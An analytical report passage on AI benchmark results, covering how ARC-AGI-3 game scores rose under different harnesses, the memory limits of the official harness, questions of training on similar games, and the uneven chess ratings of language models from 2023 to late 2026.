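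Fresh tasks give some idea of how well the skill holds up. Mondorf and colleagues tested open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) on 1,600 newly generated tasks with ten test inputs each. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the outputs right, with 83% on tasks about finding a centre and 33% on counting. But every model got all ten outputs right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. On the remaining tasks, Qwen was right on about half of the inputs. Mistakes in copying a grid could explain some of this pattern, but so could rules that fit the demonstrations and fail on other inputs, as Beger and colleagues found. These models were weaker than the best commercial ones, so the result is more useful for interpreting scores based on one or two test inputs per task than for judging the limits of AI in late 2026.

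The two explanations also overlap, because the suspected loop trains a model on successful chains of reasoning about grids, which improves both its reasoning and its familiarity with ARC. The loop needs a model that already solves some of the puzzles, so a laboratory could have collected far more successful chains from the released o3 than from GPT-4o, which scored 5%.

Better reasoning is the better-supported explanation for the jump to about 50% on the first set, if OpenAI described o3's training accurately. How much of o3-preview's further lead came from its 300 practice tasks is unknown. Training on similar puzzles probably contributed to the later scores on ARC-AGI-2, but no published experiment separates its effect from the general improvement of the models, and a higher score on the same format cannot do so either. ARC Prize concluded that future held-out sets must differ in kind from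 anything public. It applied this to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. The best models scored under 1% on it at its launch in March 2026.

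## How did scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months?

ARC-AGI-3 replaces fixed puzzles with small video games, and the player has to work out what each game is about by playing it. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player makes one move, sees what changed, and makes another. The available moves vary by game, but are drawn from five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

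The games have uninformative names, such as ar25, and come without stated rules, instructions or goals. In ar25, two objects mirror each other, so when the blue one moves three cells left, the orange one moves three cells right. In the second level, the player can also move the line of reflection, and the eighth level has 60 targets.

The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own studio to make the games. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, designers could not use letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and each game had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without training, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The final set had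 135 games: 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

The software that runs a game detects a win exactly, so a trainer can score attempts as easily and reliably as Sudoku solutions. But the player cannot consult that check during a level. It learns that it has won only when the next level appears, and until then it has no sure sign that a move brought it closer.

### A score that punishes slow play

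The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as well as on how many levels it wins. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline (the slower of the middle two, if the number is even). The score for a level is then:

```
level score = (human baseline / player's actions)²
```

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. A player that needs 20 gets 100%, one that needs 40 gets 25%, and one that needs 60 gets 11%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, which is 100 actions here. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%, and a player that would need more actions gets nothing. Beating the baseline earns only a small bonus, because the ratio is capped at 1.15.

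Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. The total score is the average over all games. If every game had five levels, a model that completed only the first level of each, using four times as many actions as a person, would score 1/15 × 1/16, or about 0.4%. Completing only the first two levels with twice as many actions as a person would score 5%. Completing all five would score 25% at that pace and 100% at the human pace.

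The scoring formula therefore pushes scores for weak play towards zero. A model that understands every game but plays clumsily gets a quarter of the marks, and one that understands only the opening levels gets almost none, so a rise from 1% to 30% can greatly exaggerate the change in ability.

High scores on this scale are hard for people to reach too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game was solved by some people, and a typical person would not solve them all.

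### What the early models got wrong

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which followed within weeks, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 of their recorded games and reasoning traces and finds three common failures.

The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without seeing what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. But it never combined the two by turning the container before dipping it, which was how to reproduce the target pattern.

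The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one game as a version of Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea. The models had presumably read a great deal about video games, and here that knowledge misled them, which is a problem for a simple explanation based on training data.

Finally, a model could win a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The game correctly signaled success, which reinforced the theory. Opus kept using it on the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, and never recovered.

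Anthropic's later models did better on ar25, the mirror game. Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions for the first level. Opus 4.8 stated the mirror rule by the fifth frame and needed 24, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Opus 5 finished all eight levels in 294 actions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model had derived an equation for the reflection by the second level, and by the eighth it was calculating where every piece should go before moving any. This description comes from a language model that ARC Prize used to review the transcript. Such accounts need some caution, because ARC Prize's two write-ups contradict each other on whether Opus 4.7 understood the mirror at all.

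Opus 5 may have seen material about ar25, because the game is public and the model's training data runs to May 2026. But memory of public games can't explain the whole improvement, because the same three models scored 0.18%, 1.5% and 30.2% on the semi-private games.

### Why ARC Prize restricted the harness

At first, ARC Prize allowed only a minimal harness for official scores, which was the same for every model and had no tools. It wanted to avoid overfitting, which it divides into two forms.

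*Task-specific overfitting* is building a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score can mean. ARC Prize therefore keeps public-set scores off the official leaderboard.

*Domain-specific overfitting* means building a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on many generated lookalikes, or write a harness with strategies for this kind of game. Such a system could do well on games it had never seen, but ARC Prize wants to measure what a model can do without special preparation, like a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time.

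The foundation supports its restriction with an experiment. It hired outside researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the remaining public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its history of frames and actions. On a variant of the game TR87, this harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

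ARC Prize concludes that success with an engineered harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games. The BP35 result supports this, but the harness did carry over to TR87, which was also not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. The result also shows that a model from the time of the 0.50% score could play one of these games almost as efficiently as a person, once it had a good way to look back at its earlier play.

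### The memory problem

The minimal harness made that difficult. After each action, it passed on the model's visible reply but discarded the private reasoning behind it. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, and some levels take a person about 50 actions. The harness could therefore drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

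The original prompt made this worse for some models. It mentioned that the reply would carry over to the next turn, but did not explicitly say that the model could write notes there. ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action name, which left them no record of their thinking. It changed the prompt in June 2026 but did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. Those six almost certainly include GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, so part of the rise from that score to later ones may come from a clearer prompt.

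In July, OpenAI tested how much memory mattered by running GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings in its own API switched on. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. *Compaction* replaces the older part of a long history with a summary, whereas the official harness cut that part off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

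OpenAI's explanation is convincing, even though the company had an obvious interest in the result and its post gives no separate score for each setting. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses them that way in its products. The official harness made Sol work the game out again at every move, which it had not been trained to do.

ARC Prize first replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. François Chollet then made this policy more specific, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. General settings that any customer can use were acceptable, even if they differ between companies, as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported.

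The headline of that article shows how easily these scores can mislead. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the official harness. Even the official scores, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, may not be comparable, because ARC Prize may have run Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

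### Scores under two harnesses

ARC Prize now reports results in two categories. The *Standard harness* is the minimal one, which carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the context management that each company built for its own models. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
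| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 97.7% (harness not named) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% (harness not named) |

The estimate for Sol comes from OpenAI's launch material for Astra, as intenex quoted it on Hacker News. The November scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. Its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches Astra's Provider Adapter score, so the November scores probably belong in that column too.

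The most widely shared comparison in September was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison and the outlet's own earlier coverage. From Sol to Astra, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in one harness and from roughly 30% to 99.9% in the other. Both are very large gains for less than two months, so the new model was much better at these games in either harness. Switching harnesses then raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

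ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down Astra's scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% with no reasoning to 99.9% at high effort. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7%, and turning reasoning off gave 35.2%.

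The memory problem may explain this odd result. With private reasoning switched off, a model has to reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. At low effort, it does a little reasoning in private, which is then lost. If so, the Adapter's 96.7% with private reasoning off must come mainly from a better record of the game, since there was little private reasoning to retain. ARC Prize has not published a test that would settle this.

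Other harnesses had a similar effect on older models. According to TNW, Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report 99.95% with the same model and a harness they describe as minimal and general-purpose. Outsiders normally have access only to the public games, so these results are probably not comparable with those in the table. But they suggest that the older models already had much of the necessary ability by July and that the official setup hid it.

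### Astra's notes and its economy of action

Some of Astra's gain on the Standard harness may come from better note-taking, since notes were its only memory there. It invented a shorthand for each game, and ARC Prize found its notes more precise and compact than those of other models. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which means lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, retract the colour-10 one to 2, then shorten the colour-8 one to 1. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the player's position and the direction it faced.

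A note like this takes a few dozen characters, whereas a grid takes over 4,000. The note also has to state a rule about the game, which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 repeatedly failed to do. Astra wrote small programs for each game when another harness let it run code. For a maze with guards, it built a route-finder, then added modules for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the screen.

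With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Instead, it found that a leading model tends either to fail to work out how a game works or to play it in about as few actions as a person.

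"More efficient than people" here refers only to the number of actions taken. That number excludes private reasoning, so a model can examine many possible moves before making one. The human testers received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves. They also cost much less, at about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, compared with about $340 per game for Astra's best run, which cost $18,817 in total.

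### What developers have disclosed about training

None of this shows whether developers trained their models on similar games. The format would suit such training well because the software detects wins automatically, ARC Prize designed its engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more, and a developer could write or generate other games for the same kind of grid. The player's lack of a verifier wouldn't prevent this training, because the reward would come from the game.

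As precautions, ARC Prize designed the private games to have little overlap with the public ones in how they work, and it reduced the public share. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for each public one. One winner's experience suggests that the two sets do differ. In ARC Prize's account of the first competition prizes, the winner reported that results on the public games were a poor guide to the private leaderboard.

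These measures work against memorising public games but are much less effective against broad training on grid games. In its official testing policy, ARC Prize threatens to remove results and exclude companies that target its evaluation sets, but it does not require developers to disclose training on similar games. The policy relies partly on trust and partly on commercial pressure. To qualify for testing, a company's interface must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with enough customers to earn that much needs models that are good at more than benchmarks.

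ARC Prize also says in its policy that it watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting. The gap is hard to interpret because ARC Prize has reversed its description of which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier, and Opus 4.8 did score 4.9% on them against about 1.5% on the semi-private games. The current policy describes the public games as harder and does not explain the change. If recent models do score lower on the public games, that is some evidence against memorisation, which should have helped most with those games.

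The developers have disclosed very little about whether they trained on similar games. A footnote in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the two changed harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but the post neither confirms nor denies training on such games. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists the model's training data only in broad categories, including public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models. It mentions no similar games there or in its discussion of the ARC-AGI-3 score.

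Anthropic's silence on whether Opus 5 trained on ARC-AGI-3 games or lookalikes is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 disclosed training on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the company later corrected it to say that these included the public test tasks as well as the public training tasks. A reader might expect a similar note if Opus 5 had trained on public ARC-AGI-3 games, but training on lookalikes from another source might not have prompted one.

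Chollet expected the big laboratories to target the games. In February 2026, before the launch, he said that scores would "go up fast" if they did so as they had with ARC-AGI-2, according to a remark reproduced in the Hacker News thread. At the time, he thought near-perfect scores were about a year away. After Astra's result, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated, but in the quoted passage he does not attribute this to targeting.

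Results from other models in the autumn are hard to explain by any single cause. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.55% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but scored 72.4% on the games, so skill at the puzzles is evidently not enough. Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model released nine days after Sonnet 5.5, scored 2.8% on the games. Anthropic could have given both models the same practice on similar games, so general ability probably matters too. But ARC Prize does not list the harness used for these scores, and Anthropic may have trained the two models differently.

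The most direct evidence on targeting comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, though he cannot tell what data Anthropic used.

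Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because ARC-AGI-3's squared and weighted score makes a moderate improvement at the bottom of the scale look enormous. Comparing the number of levels each model completed on the two sets would be fairer.

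## Why are general language models uneven at chess?

Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games have to discover the rules for themselves, whereas books and websites cover the rules, openings and strategy of chess, and players have put billions of games online. Chess otherwise resembles the puzzles, since a program can check much of it instantly and skill at it earns an AI company almost nothing. Despite easy checking and plentiful data, general language models have an erratic record at chess. An OpenAI model from 2023 played like a good club player, while most chat models of the next two years could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random.

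Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its users' games. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on steering chess programs with written instructions, used about 5.2 billion games played from 2013 to 2023. Lichess also publishes puzzles, and *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) trained a small network on 13.3 million different puzzle positions, each paired with its best move. By comparison, the first ARC set had 800 public tasks for practice.

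### Legal moves, won games and good moves

"Easy to check" can mean three things in chess. The simplest is the *legality* of a move, which a short program can check instantly. The *result* of a game is just as definite, but it comes only after dozens of moves and doesn't show which of them decided the game. The *quality of a move* is harder to check because no rule defines it. People usually use a chess engine such as Stockfish, which examines millions of positions per second and estimates who is ahead.

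Engines express the estimate in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, a test in which language models play complete games, convert it into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess, which simplifies to:

```
chance of winning (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(-0.00368 × centipawns))
```

A player who is one pawn ahead has a 59% chance of winning. A move counts as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance by at least 30 percentage points. In a level position, that means losing the equivalent of about 3.8 pawns, somewhat more than the value of a knight.

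An engine's evaluation is a very good estimate, though it can change if the engine searches for longer. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), Stockfish found the complete published solution to 98.4% of 1,008 Lichess puzzles. An engine can also rank bad moves by how bad they are, so chess comes closer than Sudoku to meeting Wei's criterion of a continuous reward.

During a game, though, a language model without tools has no engine to consult.

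### A strong player in 2023

Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Only the gaps are meaningful, so ratings from different sites or tests are not interchangeable.

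Slatton (2023) hoped to get GPT-4 to play chess at about 1000 Elo. He described the board in detail and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. In September 2023 he tried a newly released model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and estimated its rating at about 1800. It easily beat Stockfish at a level he estimated at 1700 and played respectably against the next level, 2000. Another user had gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal.

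The two attempts differed in format as well as in model. There are two common ways to write down a chess position, shown here after two moves by each side:

```
Move list (PGN):  1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
Position (FEN):   r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3
```

Chess archives store games as lists of moves, so a model trained on many of these lists can play by predicting how the text continues. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was a completion model, which continues text, whereas GPT-4 was available as a chat model, further trained to answer users' messages. Slatton made his prompt look like the record of a grandmaster game, and Nicholas Carlini, who ran similar experiments, put the names of Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen at the top of his.

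The model did more than recall old games. Carlini played a few dozen games against it in positions that had never occurred online, and it played remarkably well. Someone in Slatton's thread gave away pieces on purpose to create chaos, and the model finished that game without an illegal move. Liu and colleagues attribute its skill to memorised patterns rather than reasoning. That is compatible with these observations, because a pattern learned from many games can apply to a new position.

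### Dynomight's explanations

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight set 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Most were terrible, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the exception. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* lists the four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

1. Large enough base models (models that have only learned to continue text) can play chess, but training them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
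2. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
3. Something about the architecture of particular models matters.
4. Different types of training data compete with each other, so chess can lose out in a model that also learns a great deal else.

The first explanation fits the contrast with GPT-4, but other companies' models did not show nearly as large a gap between base and chat versions. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was itself trained to follow instructions, as its name indicates, so such training doesn't always destroy chess skill.

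One reader's theory, that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, is unlikely because about 24 of the model's 8,000 moves (0.3%) were illegal, and an engine never plays an illegal move. Another reader pointed to an OpenAI employee who had been publicly fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess. According to a reply in the comments on dynomight's post, about 100 examples brought the chat version up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but no higher. If so, the chat version must already have had most of the skill, because 100 examples are too few to learn chess from.

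Dynomight's follow-up a week later reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Willison (2024) summarises it in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* as finding that presenting the game as a chat conversation makes the moves dramatically worse. With extensive prompt engineering, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as the completion model.

This explains the gap between OpenAI's models better than the gap between companies. Other developers' base models also played badly, even though they used the same format that suited gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A shortage of chess in their training data is the more natural explanation for their poor play.

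### The chess games in GPT-4's training data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 OpenAI paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, investigates whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and uses chess puzzles as one of its tasks. Its appendix mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games as move lists, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher.

Someone at OpenAI must have chosen to include chess games and set a rating threshold to exclude the weaker ones, so the exposure to chess was more than incidental. The purpose is unknown, though, and filtering out low-quality text is routine in pretraining. The appendix also omits the number of games and whether earlier models were trained on them. The threshold of 1800 can't be assumed to explain the rating of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because the disclosure covers only GPT-4, and a model that imitates players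 above 1800 may not play at 1800 itself.

GPT-4's base models did gain some skill from the games. Burns and colleagues gave models of several sizes the moves leading up to a puzzle and asked for the next one. Before any training on puzzles, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, and in some cases better than copies of themselves trained on a much weaker model's answers.

Karpathy cited the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example of a capability that jumped because someone had added data. The disclosure supports part of this account, since GPT-4 was trained on selected chess games. The claim that the extra data caused the improvement is harder to reconcile with how the publicly available models played.

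*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that was still adding models in late 2026, includes the early language models. It calibrates its scale with engines of known strength and gives a player that chooses legal moves at random a rating of 400. A model that makes two illegal attempts at the same move forfeits the game, so its rating can fall below 400 and even below zero.

| Model | Released | Rating | Legal at first attempt |
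|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat) | November 2022 | −500 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 (chat) | March 2023 | 6 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat, later version) | June 2023 | −250 | 75.6% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (completion) | September 2023 | 1643 | 99.6% |

Among the chat models, GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5, as Karpathy's account implies. But both were worse than random play, and they differed largely in how often they proposed legal moves. A model with "3.5" in its name outplayed GPT-4 by more than 1,600 points, so the explanation can't be that the GPT-3.5 family as a whole lacked chess data.

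Karpathy's account could still be right about the underlying models. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came out half a year after GPT-4, and OpenAI may have trained both on the same chess games. The chat format would then have hidden most of the benefit from GPT-4's users. OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this. The chess ability the public saw depended at least as much on the format as on the data.

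### Losing to random moves

In 2024 Maxim Saplin began testing chat models against a player that picks its moves at random. None won a game, although a random player with the white pieces beats another random player about 10% of the time. The models either broke the rules of the test or shuffled their pieces until the game reached the 200-move limit. The older GPT-4 Turbo did better than the newer GPT-4o.

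The test grew into *LLM CHESS*. On each turn, the model can retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. It receives no record of earlier moves, and it loses if it makes three invalid attempts in a row or uses up ten exchanges without moving. Kolasani and colleagues tested over 50 models, each playing 30 games as Black.

On average, reasoning models won 45.4% of their games against the random player, and other models won 0.7%. The other models lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow instructions, and when they kept playing, they nearly always drew. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won every game.

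The best models then played a chess engine with adjustable strength, whose weakest setting corresponds to about 250 Elo on Chess.com. At low reasoning effort, o3 reached 758 Elo, slightly above the average for that site's users. Raising o4-mini's effort from low to medium cut its blunders from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length, blundered on 31.3%.

These scores also depend heavily on the harness. Kolasani and colleagues scored the games against the random player from 0 to 100, where 50 means as many wins as losses. When o4-mini received the board and the legal moves automatically and only had to make a move, its score rose from 73 to 97. Removing access to the list of legal moves instead raised o4-mini's score from 73 to 87 but lowered Grok 3 Mini's from 62 to 37. Each score comes from only 30 games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But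 the 25-point drop suggests that Grok 3 Mini relied on the list, while the list may have hindered o4-mini.

### Knowing the rules without playing well

*ChessArena* tests knowledge of the rules separately from playing skill. In one test, a model has to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking identified every piece and scored 99.9% on the moves, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well.

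In another test, the same models had to get every move right in Lichess puzzles. O3 solved 55.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.0%. Maia-1100, a small chess network designed to play like a human amateur, solved 74.6%. No language model beat Maia in the more than 800 games that Liu and colleagues ran. By 2025, then, the best reasoning models had largely mastered the part of chess that they could check themselves, but they still fell short where they needed an engine's judgement.

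The format mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from 2023. In *ChessArena*'s "blindfold" mode, the model sees only the moves so far, spread over a long conversation, and has to reconstruct the board. Without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a legal move 82.5% of the time when it saw the position and 44.6% when it played blindfold. O3 dropped only from 98.0% to 86.9%. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had played its best games from a bare move list because it could continue the list without working out the position in words, whereas reasoning models try to rebuild the board step by step and their mistakes accumulate.

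Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened a public competition, Game Arena, in August 2025. Eight models played chess from text alone, without tools or a program to validate their moves. Google promised in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that every pair of models would play more than a hundred matches, but Chessdom reported that the organisers said the first ranking was based on 40 or more. O3 won the exhibition tournament.

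By February 2026, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the table. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, attributes this to strategic reasoning and cites the models' written thoughts about king safety and piece mobility. This is weak evidence about the cause, since these terms are common in chess books and a weak player can use them too. Kelly does not say whether Google trained the models on chess.

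### Puzzles that no model could have seen

With billions of games and millions of puzzles online, a model may have seen a test position before. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this with 100 new positions from a program:

1. The program plays the first six moves of a game at random, which leads away from known openings.
2. Stockfish continues the game at a randomly chosen strength, so it makes mistakes.
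3. Stockfish at full strength looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed.
4. The program discards positions where the best move is an obvious capture.

About one game in five yields a usable puzzle. The model receives the position as text and gets a point only if it submits the best move. When Epoch AI published the test on 10 December 2025, no leading model reached 40%.

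Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best, with ratings of 2400 and 2035, got 75% right, and the others scored between 40% and 50%. With so few puzzles, even a large difference can be due to luck. A player who got 15 right might have a true success rate between about 55% and 90%. The puzzles the humans tried were also harder than average. AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on them than on the full set of 100, so the best players might have scored about 80% on the full set.

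The models improved quickly. GPT-5.2 soon reached 49%, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol led with 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That is better than three of the five human players and possibly not far behind the other two. The positions were new, so the models can't have improved by recalling particular puzzles, but they could have improved by practising on similar ones, since Epoch AI's generator is public.

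The newsletter Signal to Noise cites differences between companies' models as evidence of such practice. GPT-5.2 scored 49%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 12%, and a newer Claude Opus 10%. The newsletter argues that a model's chess skill should roughly match its general reasoning unless it is specially trained on chess, so gaps this large show which skills each company trains for.

But at least part of the gap may come from how the benchmark was scored. An audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations had frequently run out of tokens before submitting an answer, and Epoch AI had scored these cases as wrong. In full games, the Lichess leaderboard rates Claude Opus 4.5 at 1010 and GPT-5.2 at 1072, which is no real difference, though the Claude rating comes from only 17 games. In version 2 of the benchmark, Epoch AI changed how it handles models running out of tokens and retested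 every model it could. It describes the new scores as broadly similar overall, so the fix may have mattered only for some models.

### Ratings in late 2026

By November 2026, the best general models played chess at a strong amateur level. The table shows a selection from the Lichess leaderboard, with the range that has a 95% chance of including each model's true rating.

| Model | Released | Reasoning effort | Rating | Range |
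|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | medium | 2037 | 1923–2152 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | high | 1996 | 1895–2096 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | high | 1867 | 1637–2098 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | none | 1643 | 1545–1741 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | high | 1587 | 1416–1758 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | high | 1430 | 1277–1582 |
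| o3 | April 2025 | not stated | 1334 | 1079–1589 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | extra high | 501 | 359–643 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The rating comes from only 13 games, but another Google model had already led a second leaderboard. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among the 264 models on the AI Chess Leaderboard's reasoning list, with a rating of 1874.

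The models' ranking at chess does not match their performance in other domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are about equal at chess. But a month after Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, no model scored above 0.5% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Astra later scored 99.9%. If a general gain in reasoning explained Astra's result on those games, Astra would presumably be well ahead at chess too.

OpenAI's models did not improve steadily. GPT-5.1 was rated 1430 in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were both rated between 1050 and 1150. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was rated about 500, hardly better than random play, although it was stronger in other respects. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated almost 1600. A change in the training mix or some incompatibility between GPT-5.5 and the test could have caused the dip, but steady growth in general ability alone could not.

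Reasoning at length helps some models play better. Gemini 3 Flash was rated 328 with minimal thinking and 1866 at medium effort. Its chess knowledge was the same at both settings, but it needed test-time compute to use it. For GPT-5.5, thinking beyond the lowest setting made no clear difference. Extra thinking may help only if a model has learned how to analyse a position, for instance by checking the opponent's replies to each candidate move.

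Among models tested without extended reasoning, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct leads the leaderboard by about 1,000 points. The next best is GPT-5.2 with thinking switched off. Base models have improved for three years, and the web they are trained on has more and more chess on it, yet without reasoning the newer models still play worse than this completion model from 2023. The leaderboard tests the newer models as chat models, which may hide some of their skill, as it did for GPT-4o in Dynomight's experiments.

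Google co-organised a chess competition for AI models, so it had a reason to care about chess, and it may have trained its models on more chess than its rivals did. That would fit the idea that models get good at what is verifiable and what laboratories care about, but the only evidence of this extra training so far is the pattern of scores.
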